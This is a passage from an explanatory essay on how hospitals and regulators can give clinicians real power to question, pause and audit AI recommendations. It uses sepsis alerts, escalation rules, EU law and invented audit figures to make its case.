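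Howell said that, after adjusting for age and other illnesses, patients admitted in 2004 had been more than twice as likely to die unexpectedly as those admitted by the time of the interview. But Howell ran the programme, and this was a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements at the hospital may have contributed. In MERIT, a randomised trial of 23 Australian hospitals published in 2005, staff could also call an emergency team because they were worried. Calls increased, but the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unplanned intensive-care admissions and unexpected deaths did not clearly fall.

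A worry trigger is attractive for AI because it still works when the software raises no alert. If the system misses a patient's sepsis, a right to pause cannot help, since there is nothing to pause. Worry is a better reason for asking a doctor to look than for rejecting a recommendation outright, because a mistaken call takes a few minutes of the doctor's time, while general suspicion leads people to reject too many correct recommendations.

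### Equal protection and equal paperwork

An employer could promise not to punish anyone for reasonably overriding or following a recommendation, as California's vetoed AB 2575 would have required. The European Union has a similar law for people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. Under Article 10 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the staff who monitor the platforms' automated systems have special protection from adverse treatment, according to Equinet (2024), a network of equality bodies. These staff must also have authority to override automated decisions, and the platforms must evaluate the effects of those decisions at least every two years, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins explains.

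The directive protects staff whose job is to monitor the system. These staff are easier to identify than a nurse who uses the software as one of many tools.

Paperwork can undo the protection if overriding an AI requires more of it than agreeing does. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A nursing perspective on human-AI collaboration in personalized breast cancer care pathways*, propose that clinicians who override an AI should document its output, their detailed reasons, the patient's preferences and what they did. They do not ask for the same record when a clinician accepts the output, so agreeing would be quicker. A hospital could keep the burden equal and small by asking for one line in both cases, and a longer account only if someone later reviews the decision.

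Equal protection puts patients at risk, because some staff override recommendations badly. An employer could still act on a pattern of poor decisions, as long as clinicians review accepted recommendations as well as rejected ones. A nurse who had wrongly accepted ten alerts would then face the same consequences as one who had wrongly rejected ten.

### Someone else to tell, and someone who has to answer

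Adam Hart had to take his objection to the charge nurse who had given him the order. A separate route would have let him call someone with no stake in the order, such as a pharmacist or an on-call doctor. Zhang and colleagues propose sending a case to a multidisciplinary team or a digital governance lead when the AI reports low confidence, when someone uses it outside the conditions in which it was validated, or when its recommendation conflicts with a clinician's judgement on a high-risk matter. Nobody has tested the proposal, and a committee would be too slow for a patient in shock. The low-confidence rule also depends on the software detecting its own limits, which most systems cannot do accurately, according to EDPS guidance summarised in Fox Rothschild's *12 myths about automated decision making systems per the EDPS* (2025).

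Bypassing a superior can damage the relationship more than arguing with her. The damage may be smaller if the rules require a call to someone more senior. At Beth Israel, the nurse must phone a nursing supervisor after every trigger, and the resident, a doctor in training, phones the attending physician. The concern reaches both the nursing and medical hierarchies without anyone having to choose to complain.

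The resident must also come to the bedside, examine the patient and write a note with the nurse, but does not have to agree. This duty to respond addresses the failure to listen that the cockpit recordings revealed. Howell described an attending physician who sent him an angry message about being called for a fast breathing rate that the team already knew about. Four hours later the patient's heart stopped. The story is memorable, but a programme leader is less likely to tell one about a call that achieved nothing.

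Answering takes time, and Howell said the hospital found no way to reduce the work below a visit, a note and a phone call. Duke's doctors complained about far less work than that. The duty to answer would be easier to sustain if it applied only when a person objects, not to every alert. Doctors under pressure could also treat it as a formality, for example by typing "noted" from another floor.

### Challenging twice

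Structured phrases make what a junior worker says sound like procedure. Beth Israel taught its nurses to replace "I'm thinking of calling a trigger" with "Mrs. Jones has triggered. I'll meet you at the patient's bedside," which gives the doctor nothing to approve.

The two-challenge rule adds a consequence for ignoring a concern. In airlines, a pilot who gets no adequate response to two challenges assumes the colleague is incapacitated and takes the controls. TeamSTEPPS, a US government training programme for hospital staff, teaches a milder version, in which a worker who gets no proper response repeats the concern and takes it to a supervisor if the answer is still unsatisfactory.

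Airline crews can use the stronger version because both pilots know how to fly, but a nurse cannot take over a doctor's prescribing. A hospital therefore needs to back the rule with a right to pause, so that the treatment stays on hold after a second unanswered challenge. Without that right, the worker has only made the same challenge twice, as the flight engineer on Kalitta 808 and the copilot at Überlingen did.

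The rule also doesn't cover a superior who responds but is wrong. The Tupolev's instructor answered his copilot, so under a strict reading the copilot would have had no right to do anything more.

A script for questioning an AI recommendation can help only someone who has noticed a possible problem. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* (Alqaisi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) presents a seven-part memory aid for nurses who need to question a recommendation at the bedside. The researchers asked 31 professionals, eight of whom reported expertise in health care AI, to rate the relevance of each part. The average score was 0.78, below the researchers' threshold of 0.90, and they have not yet tried the aid on a ward.

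### Judging before looking

A worker who records her own view before seeing the AI's recommendation can compare the two, which is meant to reduce automation bias. Mock jurors also judged a radiologist more leniently when he had read a scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

Having people answer before they see the AI's recommendation does not always prevent them from adopting its mistakes. The skin specialists in Chanda and colleagues' experiment all answered alone first, yet they sometimes dropped a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Nobody in that experiment saw the AI's answer first, so it cannot show whether the order helped. People may also become attached to a view once they have written it down, which would make them reject more good advice.

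The record could be valuable even if it changed no decisions. A note reading "kidney failure, worried about fluids" would distinguish a nurse who saw the catheter and lost the argument from one who missed it. But the same note could hurt the nurse in court, because it would prove that she had doubts and went ahead. She therefore needs a usable way to act on her doubts.

### Testing the whole arrangement

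All these designs depend on a worker to act, but an institution can also check for itself whether wrong recommendations get through. Before launch, it could run simulations with planted errors and, in some of them, have an actor playing a senior colleague insist on the wrong answer. Comparing how often staff stopped the error with and without the actor would show how much rank mattered. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* proposes a related stress test focused on incentives. Airport security services already insert pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images to see whether screeners notice.

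Testing with planted errors would provide the evidence Green wants, but it costs money, and a small clinic may have nobody who can run it. Staff also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. An institution that tests its own purchase may prefer not to find many problems, which is a reason to have outsiders choose the errors.

### One sepsis alert, redesigned

In the example below, a hospital's software flags possible sepsis and drafts orders for a blood test, antibiotics and fluids. The example combines several of the designs. Its times are invented, and a real hospital's clinicians would have to set their own.

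| Moment | Who may act | Who must respond | If nobody responds | What the system records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alert opens | The bedside nurse enters a one-line impression | Nobody | The alert opens after one minute | The impression and the time |
| Blood test | The nurse may object | The software team, within a week | The test goes ahead | The reason for the objection |
| Antibiotics ordered | A nurse or pharmacist may pause them | The treating doctor, within 10 minutes | The on-call senior doctor takes over, and the pause ends at 20 minutes unless someone has named a specific danger | Who paused, who answered and why |
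| Fluids ordered | Any nurse may pause them | A doctor at the bedside, within five minutes | The emergency team comes, and the pause holds until a doctor has examined the patient | The same |
| No alert, but a worried nurse | The nurse may call | A doctor at the bedside, within 15 minutes | The on-call senior doctor takes over | The worry and what the doctor found |

Hart could have paused the fluids as soon as he saw the catheter. The charge nurse could have disagreed, but she could not have lifted the pause or given the job to somebody else. A doctor would have had to come.

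Melissa Beebe's patient would still have had an unnecessary blood test, but her note about leukaemia would have gone to the people who maintain the software. If ten nurses wrote the same thing in a month, the hospital would have grounds to change the alert for leukaemia patients.

If the screen prompts for the one-line impression only when an alert is waiting, the prompt itself reveals the alert. The hospital could use the same prompt for a few randomly chosen patients without alerts. Those entries would also help it find cases the software had missed, but the added prompts would cause more interruptions.

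### Auditing by role

A low override rate can mean that the software is good or that the staff have stopped objecting. To find out which, auditors have to examine recommendations that people accepted. In an invented example, a hospital collects six months of records, and experienced clinicians review every override along with 200 randomly chosen acceptances from each group of staff, without knowing what the worker decided or what happened to the patient.

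| | Doctors | Staff nurses | Agency nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations received | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Overrides | 150 (15%) | 60 (3%) | 5 (0.5%) |
| Overrides that were right | 60 | 40 | 4 |
| Wrong recommendations among 200 acceptances | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| Estimated wrong recommendations accepted | 17 | 97 | 80 |
| Estimated share of wrong recommendations stopped | 78% | 29% | 5% |

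The agency nurses' last figure comes from scaling up the sample. They accepted 995 recommendations, and 8% of those sampled were wrong, so the share they stopped is

4 / (4 + 995 × 0.08) ≈ 5%.

The agency nurses seem to have objected only when they were nearly certain. An audit that looked only at overrides would have missed this and rated them highly, since four of their five were right. The software was wrong about equally often for all three groups, in roughly 7% to 8% of cases, so better recommendations cannot explain why the agency nurses objected so rarely.

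The impressions nurses recorded before each alert could help explain why they accepted wrong recommendations. If agency nurses had noted a relevant doubt before 12 of the 16 wrong recommendations they accepted, they had seen the problem in those cases and needed protection or someone more willing to listen. If staff nurses had noted one before only two of the ten they accepted, the hospital should look at their training, their workload or the information on the screen.

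The estimates are rough because, with 16 errors in a sample of 200, the true rate could easily lie between 4% and 12%. Doctors and agency nurses may also see different patients, so the hospital should compare similar recommendations. At ten minutes a case, the 815 reviews would take about 136 hours.

Article 26 requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which would barely cover one such audit, and automatic logs may not capture spoken objections. Reviewers would also need to check whether patients received the treatments that staff had accepted, or they would miss covert overrides. Publishing results by role is safer than publishing them by name, because a nurse's override rate could become another target if it reached her manager.

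### False stops, workload and shared responsibility

Giving staff more power to stop recommendations also leads to more mistaken stops. Suppose the redesigned alert leads to 1,000 orders for fluids, of which 40 would be dangerous. Nurses pause 60% of the dangerous orders and 5% of the safe ones, which makes 24 correct pauses and 48 mistaken ones. If nurses could cancel these orders, 48 patients would go without fluids they needed. If nurses could only pause them for a doctor to review, a doctor who judges correctly nine times out of ten would protect about 22 of the 24 patients in danger and wrongly withhold fluids from about five others. Another 43 would get their fluids a few minutes late.

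To judge whether that is worthwhile, the hospital would have to measure how much harm the delay does. At ten minutes each, the 72 pauses would take 12 hours of doctors' time. That is modest across 1,000 orders, but the pauses would come at the busiest moments, and a ward with one doctor at night might not be able to respond within five minutes. A deadline that staff routinely miss may be worse than none, because nurses would learn not to expect a response.

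Giving several people the power to stop a treatment can also lead each to assume that another will do it. Students in pairs followed about as many of the aid's wrong instructions as students working alone. The redesign therefore names one person who must respond at each step, although anyone may pause the treatment. A right to pause could also expose nurses to blame if lawyers ask why they did not use it, so the protection for reasonable decisions would have to cover decisions not to pause.

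Oversight may also weaken the skill it depends on. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes a cycle in which the software does the task and the person moves into a checking role. After a hundred scans with a very accurate system, a radiologist drifts from evaluating the image to confirming the machine's answer. Letting staff handle some cases without the software would keep them in practice, but those patients would lose the benefit of a system that is usually right.

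### Removing the overseer

Sometimes an institution should stop pretending that a worker is in control. If a clerk has 30 seconds per case and sees only information the software has already used, her approval adds delay and lets everyone else blame her. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* argues that people who monitor a system from outside the decision may provide better oversight than a person who approves each output with little scrutiny. Without the clerk, responsibility would clearly rest with the employer and the developer. Overseers can also make results worse when a system rarely makes errors, as the reviewer in an earlier example did.

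The European Parliament proposed telling overseers not to interfere where this would increase risk or reduce performance, but the final text of Article 14 does not include that wording. In aviation, Airbus built flight computers that keep pilots from exceeding certain limits, while Boeing traditionally let pilots override its automation.

Data protection law gives organisations a reason to keep the clerk. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, so an agency that removed her might have to meet stricter conditions or abandon the system. This restriction protects people if it forces the agency to appoint a real decision-maker, but not if the agency keeps a clerk who only clicks to approve.

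The case for removing a worker from the process is weakest when the worker can see something the software can't and a mistake would be severe. Both were true in Hart's case. He was the only person who had looked at the catheter, so a hospital in that position should give the nurse enough power to act on what he sees. If it can't, and the system is not safe enough to run unattended, the hospital should not use the system.
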